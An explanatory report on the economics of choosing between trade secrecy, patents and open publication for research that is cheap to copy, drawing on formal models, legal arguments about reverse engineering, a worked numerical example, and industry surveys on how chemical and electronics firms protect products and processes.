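# Trade secrecy and open publication as ways to protect research that is cheap to copy

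## Secrecy, patents and publication, and what copying costs

A firm that has paid for research and found something useful can keep the result secret, apply for a patent, or publish it. Chemical makers, drug companies, software firms and developers of AI models do not all make the same choice. Much depends on how hard it is for a rival to learn the result and how much the rival must then spend to use it.

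The choice grows out of an older problem in economics. Unlike a machine, a method can serve every factory at once and work no worse for the firm that found it. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argued that because passing on information costs very little, society is best served by a price close to zero for an existing discovery. At that price nobody recovers the cost of the research. An inventor can't easily charge more, because any buyer can reproduce the information at little or no cost. Using a discovery in production also reveals at least part of it, and staff take it with them when they change employers. Even an honest sale is difficult, since a buyer cannot judge what a secret is worth until he has heard it, and by then he has it for nothing.

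A copier therefore competes with the inventor without having paid for any of the research. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield reports a study of 17 industrial innovations, most of them routine, in which he and his co-workers estimated a median rate of return of 56 percent for society as a whole and 25 percent for the firms that invested. The gap gives a sense of how much of the benefit goes to others. The sample was not random, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Economists use the term appropriability for the share of an invention's profits that the inventor keeps.

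A chemical company might find a recipe for a better catalyst, a material that speeds up a reaction without being used up, and use the catalyst in a reactor at its own plant. A web company might find a better ranking algorithm, a rule for deciding which search results or products a user sees first. The rule fits on a page and runs on the company's servers. Customers of both companies benefit from the invention without ever handling it.

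### What each option gives and gives up

TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, sets the minimum standard for protecting trade secrets. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people in the trade, it must have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Protection requires no registration and has no expiry date. It also covers things a patent office would reject, such as customer lists and unfinished work. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, also counts records of failed experiments as trade secrets, since a rival who saw them could avoid repeating the failures.

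The owner of a trade secret has a legal claim against people who steal it or break a promise of confidence, but not against a rival who reaches the same result by honest work. The protection ends permanently once the information becomes generally known. Keeping a secret also costs money. *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2012) describes the American bakery brand Thomas's, which reportedly divides the recipe for its English muffins so that only seven employees know every step. The company still went to court when one of the seven accepted a job with a competitor.

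A patent is a government grant of the exclusive right to make, use and sell an invention. Under TRIPS it lasts at least 20 years from the filing date, and it applies even to a rival who invented the same thing independently. In exchange, the applicant must describe the invention clearly enough for a skilled person to carry it out. This disclosure can help imitators. Mansfield asked firms about products they had left unpatented, and for two of those products a patent would have reduced the money and time a rival needed to imitate them, because the firm would have had to disclose what it was successfully keeping secret. A patent also has force only in the countries that granted it, but anyone anywhere can read it. Many patent offices publish an application before they decide on it, so an applicant whom the examiners turn down may have disclosed the secret without getting a patent.

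Patents suit some inventions better than others. A formula defines a chemical compound precisely, but the boundaries of patents in information technology are often unclear, as Hall and colleagues point out. The European Patent Office also does not grant patents on software as such, although its American counterpart does. The web company may therefore struggle to get or enforce a patent on its ranking rule.

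Open publication means making technical knowledge public, in a paper, a report, code or a model release, without a patent that restricts its use. The firm gives up any power to keep rivals from using the result, but nobody can later patent it and shut the firm out of its own discovery, because examiners grant patents only on inventions that are new. Publishing for this purpose is called defensive publication. An archived WIPO page, *What is a trade secret?*, explains that a secret does not count as prior art, the existing knowledge against which examiners test an application, because it is not public. A rival who finds the catalyst recipe through its own research might well patent it. A firm can also publish for the record and leave out or disguise the part that rivals most want. Some economic models suggest other reasons to publish, such as persuading a rival to abandon a race.

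| | Trade secret | Patent | Open publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders learn | Nothing, while the secret holds | The written invention, without the know-how around it | Whatever the firm releases |
| Can the owner stop a copier? | Only one who got the secret dishonestly | Yes, where the patent is in force | No |
| Can the owner stop an independent discoverer? | No | Yes | No |
| Can a rival patent the same thing later? | Possibly | No | No |
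| Duration | Until the secret gets out | Usually 20 years from filing | Permanent |

Firms often combine these options. They have to keep an invention secret before applying for a patent, because an invention that is already public is generally no longer new enough to patent. A single product may also contain many inventions that its maker protects in different ways. Hall and colleagues cite the economist Ashish Arora's work on the early organic chemical industry, where firms patented individual compounds but kept secret how they combined them. A compound is easy to describe in a legal claim, whereas knowledge from trial and error is hard to write down, and a patent on it would reveal a great deal while covering very little. Software firms similarly sell a program in machine-readable form under copyright and keep the human-readable source code secret.

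### Products, processes and know-how

Firms sell product innovations to customers, who can examine them. A process innovation is a way of making or delivering things, and it stays inside the plant or on the server. The catalyst recipe is a process. The ranking algorithm is like one too, because users see the order of the results but not the rule behind it. If the web company put the rule into a program that customers install on their own computers, it would be much closer to a product, and a determined customer could reverse-engineer the program.

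Searle (2021), in *The economic and innovation impacts of trade secrets*, a review for the UK's Intellectual Property Office, concludes that firms prefer patents for products and secrecy for processes. Rivals can often figure out how a product works by examining it, so its maker loses little by describing it in a patent.

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have but have not written down, such as an operator's sense of when a reactor is about to go wrong. Rivals can't get it from a patent or a published paper, even when nobody is hiding it. They have to hire the people who have it or build up the same experience.

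### Finding out, making a copy, and getting caught

The phrase "cheap copying" can refer to quite different things, and confusion between them causes much of the disagreement about secrecy.

One cost of copying is finding out how the thing works. A rival can do this by reverse engineering, which the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* describes as taking something apart to determine how it was made. Reverse engineering is generally lawful, and so is independent discovery, where a rival finds the same thing through its own research. The manual also notes that public use of an invention alerts competitors that a solution exists and may encourage them to look harder for it. The remaining route is leaks through departing staff or business partners.

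Analytical detection is a broader term for learning from a sample, or from outputs, what a product contains, how it was made, or whether somebody copied it. A chemist might look for traces of catalyst in a finished plastic, and an engineer might send a search engine thousands of queries and study the order of the results. How much this reveals varies widely. Mansfield reports that an imitator could often determine a new drug's composition quickly and at fairly low cost, which is one reason drug firms value patents so highly.

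Replication cost is what a rival must spend to make a working copy once it knows how. For the catalyst this is a large sum. Even with the recipe, the rival must make the catalyst in quantity, run a pilot plant to check that the laboratory result holds at scale, buy reactors and pipework, train operators and get through a difficult start-up period.

The ranking algorithm is easy to copy. A programmer who has read the page can write the code, and a rival who has obtained the code can copy it repeatedly for almost nothing. WIPO's *Trade secrets and digital objects* attributes the ease of stealing and spreading digital information in general to the ease of storing and transmitting it. It gives the example of an imaginary firm that sells energy-saving software. The firm shares some of its data with a research institute, but keeps the algorithm on encrypted servers and lets only a small team of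 engineers see it. Copying the business around the ranking algorithm may be more expensive, since a rival with the ranking rule would still need its own servers and users, and perhaps a record of what those users click on.

Measurements of imitation do not always separate these costs. Mansfield and his colleagues studied 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, and found that imitating a product cost on average about 65 percent of what the innovator had spent. For about half of the products the ratio was either below 40 percent or above 90. Their definition of imitation cost includes every stage from applied research to the pilot plant, equipment and marketing, so it combines part of the cost of finding out with the cost of replication. It also covers only products, and so leaves out production processes, such as the catalyst used in a reactor. For about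 one product in seven, the imitator would have to spend at least as much as the innovator, often because the innovator had know-how from specialised experience that no patent discloses.

Protection also depends on whether the owner can detect copying. If a rival copies a product, the owner can buy one and inspect it. But if a rival uses a copied catalyst inside its own plant, the chemical it sells may look the same as anyone else's. A patent on the process is then worth little, because its owner does not know whom to sue. Article 34 of TRIPS addresses this problem by letting courts order a defendant who sells an identical product to prove that it was made by a different process. Courts may do this, for example, when the patent owner has made reasonable efforts to discover the process and failed.

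Firms' investment plans reflected the same worry. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, reports that in 1974 major American chemical firms expected to use foreign subsidiaries to exploit 72 percent of their projects aimed at entirely new products abroad, but only 17 percent of those aimed at entirely new processes. For the other 83 percent of process projects, they planned to rely on exports. The firms told Mansfield that illegal imitation by foreign firms was much harder to detect for a process than for a product. Secrecy has a similar weakness, since a firm that cannot see inside a rival's plant cannot easily tell whether the rival stole a process or rediscovered it independently.

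### Does cheap copying favour secrecy or publication?

The case for secrecy seems stronger when copying is cheaper. Suppose a rival would have to spend 5 million dollars to work out the chemical company's catalyst recipe and 200 million to build the plant. If the company publishes the recipe, the rival's total bill falls by about 2 percent, and most rivals who stayed away before will still stay away. Now suppose that working out the web company's ranking rule would also cost 5 million dollars, but that putting it into code costs 50,000. If the web company publishes the rule, the rival's bill falls by 99 percent, which removes the only real barrier to copying.

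The argument assumes, however, that the 5 million dollars is a real obstacle. Rivals may be able to infer the rule from the results, hire someone who knows it, or be a few months from finding it themselves. In that case secrecy gives the web company only a short period in which it alone can use the invention, and because replication is so cheap, that lead ends almost as soon as the secret does. By publishing, the company then gives up little that it would not soon have lost anyway, and it stops a competitor from patenting the rule first. The chemical company can be more relaxed about publishing, since its rivals would still have to build a plant, but it may also have less reason to publish if nobody can see into the reactor. A low replication cost therefore makes losing a secret more damaging, but it does not determine how long the secret would have lasted.

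## Economic models of the choice between secrecy and publication

Most formal economic models of this choice compare secrecy with a patent, and a smaller group deals with why a firm would give a result away. Their predictions about which inventions firms keep secret differ, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what a patent costs and what rivals are working on.

### The basic inequality

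Moser (2007), in *Why Don't Inventors Patent?*, reduces the choice to one inequality. An invention yields a profit of π each year. The inventor keeps a share θₚ of it with a patent or a share θₛ with secrecy, and imitators erode the rest. Profit that arrives later is worth less today, so each year of waiting multiplies it by a discount factor δ, a number a little below 1. The patent also costs Cₚ, which covers official fees, attorneys and a search of earlier patents. The inventor adds up the years from t = 0 to T, when the patent expires, and patents if

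Σ θₚ δᵗ π − Cₚ ≥ Σ θₛ δᵗ π

A patent pays for itself when (θₚ − θₛ) π Σ δᵗ ≥ Cₚ, where θₚ and θₛ are the shares of profit the inventor keeps with a patent and with secrecy, π is the invention's annual profit, δ is the discount factor, and Cₚ is the cost of the patent. If a patent costs 50,000 dollars and the discount rate is 10 percent, 1 dollar a year over a 20-year patent is worth about 9.50 dollars today. An inventor who would keep 50 percent of the profit with a patent and 40 percent with secrecy then gains from patenting once the invention earns more than about 53,000 dollars a year. For an invention earning 10 million dollars a year, the patent adds about 9.5 million in present value. But if the inventor would keep 60 percent with secrecy, a patent loses money whatever the invention earns, and the loss grows with the profit.

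Moser assumes that θₛ varies much more between industries than θₚ does, because some products are easier to take apart than others. Inventors should therefore patent more where copying is easy, and a scientific advance that helps reverse engineering should push them towards patents. Differences between industries should also be widest for the most profitable inventions, since π multiplies the gap between θₛ and θₚ. Moser's records of exhibits at world's fairs between 1851 and 1915 fit the model, with patenting depending more on industry than on anything else in the data.

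The sums stop at year T, although a secret can outlast a patent. Moser treats the extra years as negligible, partly because discounting shrinks their value. This is reasonable for a steady profit. At a 10 percent discount rate, even a profit that lasts forever has only about 14 percent of its present value in the years after a 20-year patent expires. Those years can matter more when profits grow. Moser's opening example is Coca-Cola, whose recipe dates from 1886. A patent would have expired in 1903, and the number of plants bottling the drink rose from 2 in 1899 to more than 1,000 in 1920.

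The inequality also takes θₛ as given, but in practice the strength of a secret depends on what its owner reveals, what rivals conclude from that, and whether they are working on the same problem.

### What a rival can infer

In Moser's model, inventors are more likely to patent a bigger invention, provided that patents protect it better than secrecy does. Anton and Yao's *Little patents and big secrets* (2004) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for industries where patents are weak.

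In one model, two firms sell the same good. The first has found a cheaper way to make it, and only that firm knows how much cheaper. It decides whether to patent the method and how much of it to disclose, with or without a patent. The second firm, which has done no research, sees the disclosure and either keeps its old method or copies the new one. If it copies a patented method, it risks a lawsuit and expects to lose a fraction g of its sales revenue in damages. Both firms then decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises.

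Disclosure affects the innovator's profit in two ways. The rival learns a cheaper method, which lowers that profit. The rival also infers that the innovator has low costs and will produce a lot, so it produces less itself, which raises the innovator's profit.

Suppose the old method costs 50 dollars a unit, no customer would pay more than 100 dollars, and a copier expects to lose 5 percent of its revenue in damages (for instance, because it has an even chance of owing a 10 percent royalty). Anton and Yao's equations imply that if the new method costs more than about 47 dollars a unit, the innovator patents it and discloses everything. The rival doesn't copy it because the saving would not cover the damages. If the new method costs between about 37 and 47 dollars, the innovator patents it but discloses only part of it. The rival copies that part, and the expected damages work like a licence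 fee.

An innovator whose cost falls below about 37 dollars does not patent. At a cost of 20 dollars, it would publish just enough for its rival to produce at about 39 dollars and keep the rest secret. If it patented a method this good, the rival would copy it anyway, and the damages would be less than the innovator earns from its cost advantage. Because only a firm with a very good method would give up a patent, doing so also signals the method's quality to the rival, and the firm can reveal less. The 37-dollar threshold is the most profitable one for the innovator, and in other equilibria firms switch to secrecy only at lower costs.

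Anton and Yao offer the Ford Motor Company as a possible example. Between 1913 and 1915 Ford let journalists write at length about its new, unpatented moving assembly line, and one series of articles became a 440-page book. The articles still left out some of what a competitor needed to make the system work. Ford may have wanted competitors to see how low its costs were. Hall and colleagues doubt that this was a free choice, because the assembly line was mainly a way of organising work and Ford may not have been able to patent it.

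Anton and Yao assume that obtaining a patent costs nothing, which makes patents look better for small inventions than they are. They also assume in the main model that the rival does no research of its own, so there is no risk that somebody else will patent the method first.

### Rivals who find the same thing

Another application for a patent on the telephone arrived at the patent office two hours after Alexander Graham Bell's. Kultti, Takalo and Toikka (2006), in *Simultaneous Model of Innovation, Secrecy, and Patent Policy*, start from this case and argue that simultaneous inventions are especially common in software, telecommunications and other industries where technical standards lead everyone to work on the same problems.

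Kultti, Takalo and Toikka (2007), in *Secrecy versus patenting*, give a two-firm example. Each firm succeeds in its research with probability β, and must choose between a patent and secrecy before it knows whether the other has succeeded. Secrecy protects the invention with probability α, and a patent does so with probability αₚ. If protection fails, anyone can use the invention and profits disappear. A firm that alone controls the invention earns the monopoly profit. If both firms hold the secret, each earns at most half that profit. If both apply for a patent, each has an even chance of getting it.

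Suppose that β is 0.5, that a secret holds 80 percent of the time, and that two holders would split the monopoly profit evenly. If the rival would also choose secrecy, a successful firm that keeps its result secret expects 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), or 60 percent of the monopoly profit. With a patent it expects αₚ, so the patent is better if it holds more than 60 percent of the time. If the rival would patent, secrecy earns a profit only when the rival has failed, so the firm expects 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. A patent then gives 0.75 × αₚ, which is better if αₚ is above 53 percent.

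A patent that holds 65 percent of the time is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does, even though a secret would be safer against leaks. Both firms patent, and each expects about 49 percent of the monopoly profit, compared with 60 percent if neither had patented. As Kultti and colleagues put it, a firm in this position is choosing between patenting and letting a competitor patent. The pressure to patent is weaker when independent discovery is unlikely. With β at 0.1, a patent would have to hold 76 percent of the time to be clearly better than the same secret.

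The full model has many innovators and many ideas. If patents are very weak, all firms keep secrets, and if patents are strong, all firms patent. In between, some firms patent and others keep secrets, and strengthening patents in this range moves more firms from secrecy to patents without raising spending on research.

The result depends on an earlier inventor's legal rights. Some countries grant prior-user rights, which let a firm that already used an invention in secret keep using it after someone else patents it. Broad prior-user rights make secrecy safer because a rival's patent is less of a threat.

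Hall and colleagues describe a model by Mosel (2011) that adds filing costs and inventions of different quality to this framework. Firms in the model keep small inventions secret to save the fees and patent large ones before a rival does, the reverse of Anton and Yao's result. *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* reaches the same conclusion as Mosel but says the disagreement can be settled only with data. Hall and colleagues think big patents and small secrets fit the evidence much better. They add that the ability to keep an invention secret, the variable Moser put first, may matter more than the invention's size.

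### Why the law lets rivals take products apart

Friedman, Landes and Posner (1991), in *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law*, ask why an inventor would choose the weaker legal protection of secrecy, and why the law keeps it weak. They describe three inventors who would reasonably choose it. The first has an invention of modest value. A patent would cost money in every case, while guarding the secret is expensive only if it proves worth stealing. The second expects nobody else to find her invention within the life of a patent. The third cannot get a patent, perhaps because the examiners consider the invention obvious, but thinks that rivals will need years to find it. The last two are in effect betting that the patent system undervalues their inventions. Rivals are free to prove them wrong by finding the same thing, and if none does, the inventors collect a larger reward.

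This explains why the law tolerates independent discovery, but the law could still ban reverse engineering. Friedman and colleagues give two main arguments against a ban. First, it would be expensive to enforce, because a court would find it hard to tell whether a rival had taken a product apart or done its own research. Second, reverse engineering often leads to a better product. Every firm builds on other firms' knowledge, and the members of an industry might well agree in advance to let each other study their products, because each could expect to gain more than it lost. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that allowing reverse engineering may lead makers to spend money on designs that are harder to take apart.

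Their model of a firm's defences also shows that preventing theft is worth more when a secret is unlikely to get out in other ways. A firm can lose a secret through theft, with probability p, or through accident and lawful reverse engineering, with probability q. The overall chance of loss is p + q − pq. If q is 0.9, eliminating a 10 percent risk of theft lowers that chance only from 91 to 90 percent. If q is 0.1, the same precaution lowers it from 19 to 10 percent. Locks and confidentiality agreements therefore do more for a process hidden in a plant than for a product that any customer can take apart.

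The legal case for reverse engineering assumes that it takes effort. *The Law and Economics of Reverse Engineering* (Samuelson and Scotchmer, 2002) divides a copier's work into noticing the product, taking it apart, building a competing version and bringing it to market. This work delays the copier, which gives the innovator time to earn back its research costs. The expense of the work can protect the innovator even without a delay, because a rival who would have to spend 5 million dollars on copying should be willing to pay up to that amount for a licence.

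Samuelson and Scotchmer think this protection is usually enough for manufactured goods, since much of the know-how stays in the factory when the product is sold. Software and chips carry more of their know-how inside the product. When copying chip layouts became fast and cheap, Congress passed the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984, which lets rivals study a chip but requires them to do their own engineering work before selling a new one. Samuelson and Scotchmer support that restriction. They think the right to reverse-engineer is sound policy as long as reverse-engineering is slow or costly, but may need limits when it is fast and cheap.

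Cheap copying can also slow imitation. Hall and colleagues describe a model by Henry and Ruiz-Aliseda (2012) in which the first imitator has to pay a large sum to work out the product, but later imitators can copy the first one for nothing. Each would rather go second, so they all wait, and the inventor has the market to itself in the meantime. This requires a product that is expensive to work out but cheap to copy afterwards. The model fits a web company whose ranking rule is hard to infer but easy to code, as long as its rivals don't expect to keep the rule secret once they have it.

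### Publishing to keep others from patenting

Firms in Kultti and colleagues' model can patent an invention or keep it secret, but they can't publish it. Hall and colleagues point out that a firm could instead block a competitor's patent by publishing the invention first. In the model, this would earn the firm nothing, because everyone could use the invention and competition would remove the profit. Such defensive publication makes sense for a firm that mainly wants to keep using its own method, or that makes money from something else.

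A publication can also make patents harder to get, even when it describes only part of an invention. Patent examiners ask whether an application goes far enough beyond what is already public, so each published result raises the standard for everyone. Hall and colleagues cite several models based on this effect, including one by Baker and Mezzetti (2005). In *Publish or Perish* (2000), the legal scholar Gideon Parchomovsky considered a firm that is losing a patent race. The firm has little chance of getting the patent itself, but it may prevent the leader from getting one by publishing what it has.

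In a model by Ponce (2007), which Hall and colleagues also summarise, the first inventor combines publication with secrecy. It fears that a second firm will develop something similar and patent it, which could shut the first inventor out. It therefore publishes enough to remove the second firm's reason to patent and keeps the rest secret. This works when patents are weak and competition in the product market isn't too fierce, because the first inventor must be able to tolerate a competitor with the same invention.

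How much a firm must disclose to block a patent depends on the invention. A chemical company might describe a reaction and its catalyst well enough to block a patent on them and still say little about how to run the plant. But a description that blocks a patent on a one-page ranking rule is likely to contain the whole rule.

### Other reasons to publish

Publication can discourage a rival from continuing. In a model by Gill (2008), which Hall and colleagues review, the firm ahead in a research race can reveal an intermediate result. This gives the follower technical help, but it also shows that the leader is committed to the project. If the remaining development work is expensive, the leader would continue only with a good chance of winning, so the follower believes the signal and gives up. If the development cost is moderate, the follower drops out simply because it is behind, and the leader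 has no need to publish.

A firm may also need to convince outsiders with money, but, as Arrow pointed out, a buyer can't value a secret without hearing it. Hall and colleagues describe an answer by Anton and Yao (1994), in which an inventor without a patent tells the idea to one of two competing companies before any contract exists. The company could use the idea without paying, but it pays because the inventor could otherwise tell its competitor. In a later model by Anton and Yao, an inventor agrees to talk without a confidentiality agreement because buyers who have signed one may fear a lawsuit if they reject the idea and later produce something similar.

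*Intellectual Property Protection and Financial Markets* argues that patent disclosure narrows the gap between what a company and its shareholders know, which makes the shares easier to trade and new equity easier to raise. The argument is about patents, but a published result that outsiders can check should narrow the gap too, although publication gives the company no right to exclude imitators. Anton and Yao warn that a message meant for investors or partners is likely to also reach competitors.

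Researchers use published work to show colleagues and other employers what they can do, so a firm that forbids publication may have to pay more to hire the same people. The hiring benefit comes from a policy that applicants can rely on, and a single paper adds little to it. A firm can therefore publish much of its research to attract researchers and still withhold the few results its rivals would most want.

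Publishing can also increase demand for something the firm sells. A company that rents out servers gains when more people use software that needs them, so it may give the software away. Setting a standard can help a firm too, because its format or technique becomes more useful to it when suppliers and customers build around it. They are more willing to do so if nobody can later charge them for using it. Sharing among many firms can break down, however. Gambardella and Hall (2006), as summarised by Hall and colleagues, find that each participant is tempted to take the shared knowledge and keep its own improvements private. The temptation grows with the number of participants and the value of what each one adds. A licence that requires users to keep the software open, such as the General Public License, can keep the sharing going.

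*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines several of these motives. A foundation model is a large AI model that other companies adapt for their own products. Xu and colleagues study a developer that sets a licence fee and a degree of openness, ranging from good documentation to downloadable weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. A customer company then adapts the model for its users. In a second period, a competing developer appears, and the customer can switch to it.

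Openness makes the first developer's model cheaper to adapt, so the customer uses it more. But some of the published tools and information also work with the competitor's model, which makes switching easier. The customer also gains experience with the first model, and in the main version of the analysis that experience does not help with any other model.

The best policy for the developer depends on how much this experience is worth. If it is worth little, the customer will leave anyway, so the developer publishes everything and charges a high fee to earn what it can in the first period. If it is worth more, the developer can keep the customer by restricting openness, which makes leaving harder. If it is worth a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to encourage use and can be more open again, though not fully. The most open developers may therefore be those that do not expect to keep their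 customers. When the experience is worth a great deal, a law requiring full openness could backfire. The developer could no longer hold the customer, so it would raise its fee, and the harm from that could exceed the benefit of easier adaptation. This danger can disappear if the customer's experience carries over to other models.

Xu and colleagues assume that the quality of the underlying model is fixed. The competitor in their analysis already has its own model and gains only a cheaper route to customers. Their analysis therefore has little relevance to a developer deciding whether to publish a training method that would let rivals build a better model.

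In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers how openness affects society. He expects more openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. In the longer term, he worries that sharing source code and scientific results could leave the leading developers of advanced AI almost level. A developer with a narrow lead might then lose the race if it used any safety method that caused delay. He thinks openness about safety techniques and developers' goals is good on most counts. In the economic models, a short head start only means lost profit, but in Bostrom's analysis it could be dangerous.

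### A worked example

Suppose that an invention earns a firm π = 10 million dollars a year while no one else uses it, and nothing afterwards. The discount rate r is 0.1. If the firm keeps the invention secret, it has a constant risk h per year of losing the secret, so the chance that the secret survives for t years is e^(−ht), and its average life is 1/h years. The expected discounted profits from secrecy add up to π/(r + h). If the firm publishes, it still has a head start of τ years while rivals build their own versions, which is worth π(1 − e^(−rτ))/r. Publication also brings side benefits worth B, such as easier hiring or more customers. Publishing is the better choice if the head start plus B is worth more than the secret.

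| | Chemical process | Algorithm in software that customers install | Same algorithm on the firm's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of losing the secret, h | 0.05 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Average life of the secret | 20 years | 1 year | 4 years |
| Value of the secret | 66.7 million | 9.1 million | 28.6 million |
| Head start after publication, τ | 3 years | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Value of the head start | 25.9 million | 4.9 million | 4.9 million |
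| Side benefits needed, B | 40.7 million | 4.2 million | 23.7 million |

The two algorithm columns describe the same rule, which takes half a year to copy in both cases. They differ only in how much a rival can see. To justify publication, the side benefits would have to be worth 4.2 million if the rule sits in customers' computers and 23.7 million if it sits on the server. At the same discount rate, these amounts equal about 0.4 million and 2.4 million a year over all future years. A modest gain in recruitment could justify publication in the first case, but in the second the gain would have to equal nearly a quarter of the profit that the secret earns.

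The chemical process needs the largest side benefits to justify publication, even though publishing it leaves the longest head start, because its secret lasts so long that it is worth much more than a three-year lead. If the secret were as fragile as the one on the server, with h at 0.25, it would be worth 28.6 million against 25.9 million for the head start, and 2.7 million of side benefits would be enough. High replication costs therefore do reduce the side benefits needed, but in the table the long life of the chemical secret outweighs this effect.

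On the same figures, complete control for 20 years would be worth 86.5 million dollars. Leaving aside fees, a patent would have to preserve about 77 percent of that value to match secrecy for the chemical process, about 33 percent for the server algorithm, and about 11 percent for the algorithm in installed software. Even a weak patent would beat secrecy for the installed software, if the firm could get one.

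The calculation gives a firm that publishes a head start but assumes that a firm relying on secrecy stops making a profit as soon as the secret leaks. This understates the value of secrecy, because rivals who learn a leaked recipe also need time to build a plant. If the firm keeps the same head start after a leak, the side benefits needed rise to 49.4 million for the chemical process, 8.6 million for the installed software and 27.2 million for the server. The change matters most for the installed software, where the required figure doubles, because that secret is likely to leak soon and the head start afterwards makes up much of its value.

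In other respects the calculation overstates the value of secrecy. It assumes that losing the secret does no harm beyond ending the profit, although a rival might then patent the invention. It also leaves out the cost of guarding the secret.

These models treat h and B as constants, but both vary in practice. The risk of independent discovery rises when other laboratories publish related work, and a firm can lower the risk of leaks by spending more on security. The side benefits also depend on competitors, since a paper attracts fewer recruits if every other employer lets its researchers publish too. The models also treat each invention separately, although publishing one result may make a firm's next one easier for rivals to find.

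## What firms say: surveys of secrecy and imitation

The models in the previous section depend on quantities that no company reports, such as the share of an invention's profit that secrecy would preserve. Economists have tried to learn about them by surveying the managers who run industrial research. In most industries, these managers think that a head start over rivals protects an innovation better than a patent does, and that secrecy protects a new process better than a patent does.

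### How managers rate secrecy, patents and lead time

In the early 1980s, Levin, Klevorick and colleagues ran what economists call the Yale survey, reported in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987). They asked 650 research executives in 130 manufacturing industries to score each form of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Each executive described what was typical of the industry, so that nobody had to reveal their own employer's policy.

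Secrecy averaged 4.3 for new processes and 3.6 for new products, while patents averaged 3.5 for processes and 4.3 for products. Lead time scored higher than both, at 5.1 for processes and 5.4 for products. Levin and colleagues point out that secrecy suits products badly partly because firms want to advertise them.

Patent ratings varied widely by industry. Makers of organic chemicals gave product patents 6.1 and process patents 4.1. Computer makers gave them 3.4 and 3.3, and semiconductor makers 4.5 and 3.2. Among the 18 industries with the most replies, drugs was the only one where most executives thought product patents worked better than every alternative.

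A score of 4 out of 7 may mean different things to different people. In the Carnegie Mellon survey of American industrial laboratories in 1994, Cohen, Nelson and Walsh therefore asked managers for what percentage of their innovations over the past three years each method had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage. The survey drew 1,478 replies, and the main analysis in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000) uses the 1,165 from all but the smallest firms. The table gives the average percentages for some chemical and electronics industries.

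| Industry | Products: secrecy | Products: patents | Products: lead time | Processes: secrecy | Processes: patents | Processes: lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chemicals | 48 | 39 | 38 | 58 | 30 | 26 |
| Plastic resins | 56 | 33 | 38 | 63 | 21 | 24 |
| Drugs | 54 | 50 | 50 | 68 | 36 | 36 |
| Computers | 44 | 41 | 61 | 43 | 30 | 40 |
| Semiconductors | 60 | 27 | 53 | 58 | 23 | 48 |
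| Communications equipment | 47 | 26 | 66 | 35 | 15 | 43 |
| All industries | 51 | 35 | 53 | 51 | 23 | 38 |

Chemical makers relied on secrecy for their processes about twice as often as on lead time. Makers of computers and communications equipment relied mainly on lead time for their products, which a rival can buy and dismantle. Rivals can also examine semiconductors, yet their makers gave secrecy the highest score for products in this group. Only 18 semiconductor laboratories and 25 computer laboratories answered, and answers varied a good deal within each industry, so gaps of a few points mean little.

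The percentages also give every innovation equal weight. As Cohen and colleagues point out, a method that protects only 10 percent of a firm's innovations could still protect 90 percent of their total value, if it covers the few that make most of the money.

Secrecy seems to have become more important between the two surveys. Cohen and colleagues compared large firms in 33 industries that both surveys covered. Secrecy ranked first or second for protecting products in none of these industries in the Yale data, but in 24 of them in 1994. For processes the number rose from 12 to 31. The change in the question may explain some of this, although secrecy also rated just behind lead time and far ahead of patents for products in a 1995 National Science Foundation pilot survey of 236 firms, which used a scale like Yale's. Cohen and colleagues do not know the cause, but they suggest that competition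 had grown and that a firm can tighten secrecy faster and more cheaply than it can build a longer lead. A maker of communications equipment told them that low cost was one advantage of secrecy.

Managers in other countries do not all share this view. Hall and colleagues report that when researchers asked Japanese firms the same questions, the average manager thought secrecy effective for 26 percent of product innovations, compared with 51 percent in the United States. The ratings for patents were almost the same in the two countries. At the time, Japan gave a patent to the first firm to file, while American law favoured the first to invent. An inventor who kept an invention secret in Japan therefore ran a greater risk that a rival would patent it, which is the risk that Kultti and colleagues model.

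### Patented molecules and secret processes

In surveys, chemical firms rate patents more highly than firms in almost any other industry, and they also keep their processes secret more than most. These answers are consistent because a patent owner has to prove infringement, which is easier for a product on sale than for a process used inside a competitor's plant.

Levin and colleagues think chemical firms most likely rate patents highly because it is easy to check whether a rival is selling the same molecule. Makers of simple machines, such as compressors and power tools, give patents the next-highest ratings.

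A process patent offers much less of this advantage, because its owner cannot easily see inside a rival's plant. A researcher at one chemical company told Cohen and colleagues that the company hesitates to patent a process that is difficult to police. An executive at a chemical company asked, "Will a patent teach our competitors and give the shop away?"

Patent applications follow the same pattern. In the Carnegie Mellon data, laboratories in basic chemicals applied for patents on 51 percent of their product innovations and 26 percent of their process innovations. Drug laboratories applied for patents on 96 percent of their product innovations, such as new compounds, and 42 percent of their process innovations, such as new ways of making a compound.

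Neither form of protection for processes is complete. In the Yale survey, 34 industries rated no method of protecting a process above 5 out of 7. They included organic chemicals, pesticides and drugs, the three industries that rated product patents highest. Industries usually rated patents higher for products than for processes, but petroleum refining gave process patents 4.9 and product patents 4.3, perhaps because refiners sell similar fuels and do most of their inventing in the refinery.

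Most surveys can't show whether a firm uses patents and secrecy for the same invention, because a large firm may patent some inventions and hide others. *Protecting Innovation Through Patents and Trade Secrets* (Crass, Garcia Valero and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by studying German firms that had introduced only one innovation. Of these firms, 39 percent used both methods. Those that did tended to aim for more novel innovations and to work in fields where the technology was more uncertain. They also earned significantly more from innovations that were new to the market. The two methods may strengthen each other, but firms with better inventions may also take more trouble to protect them.

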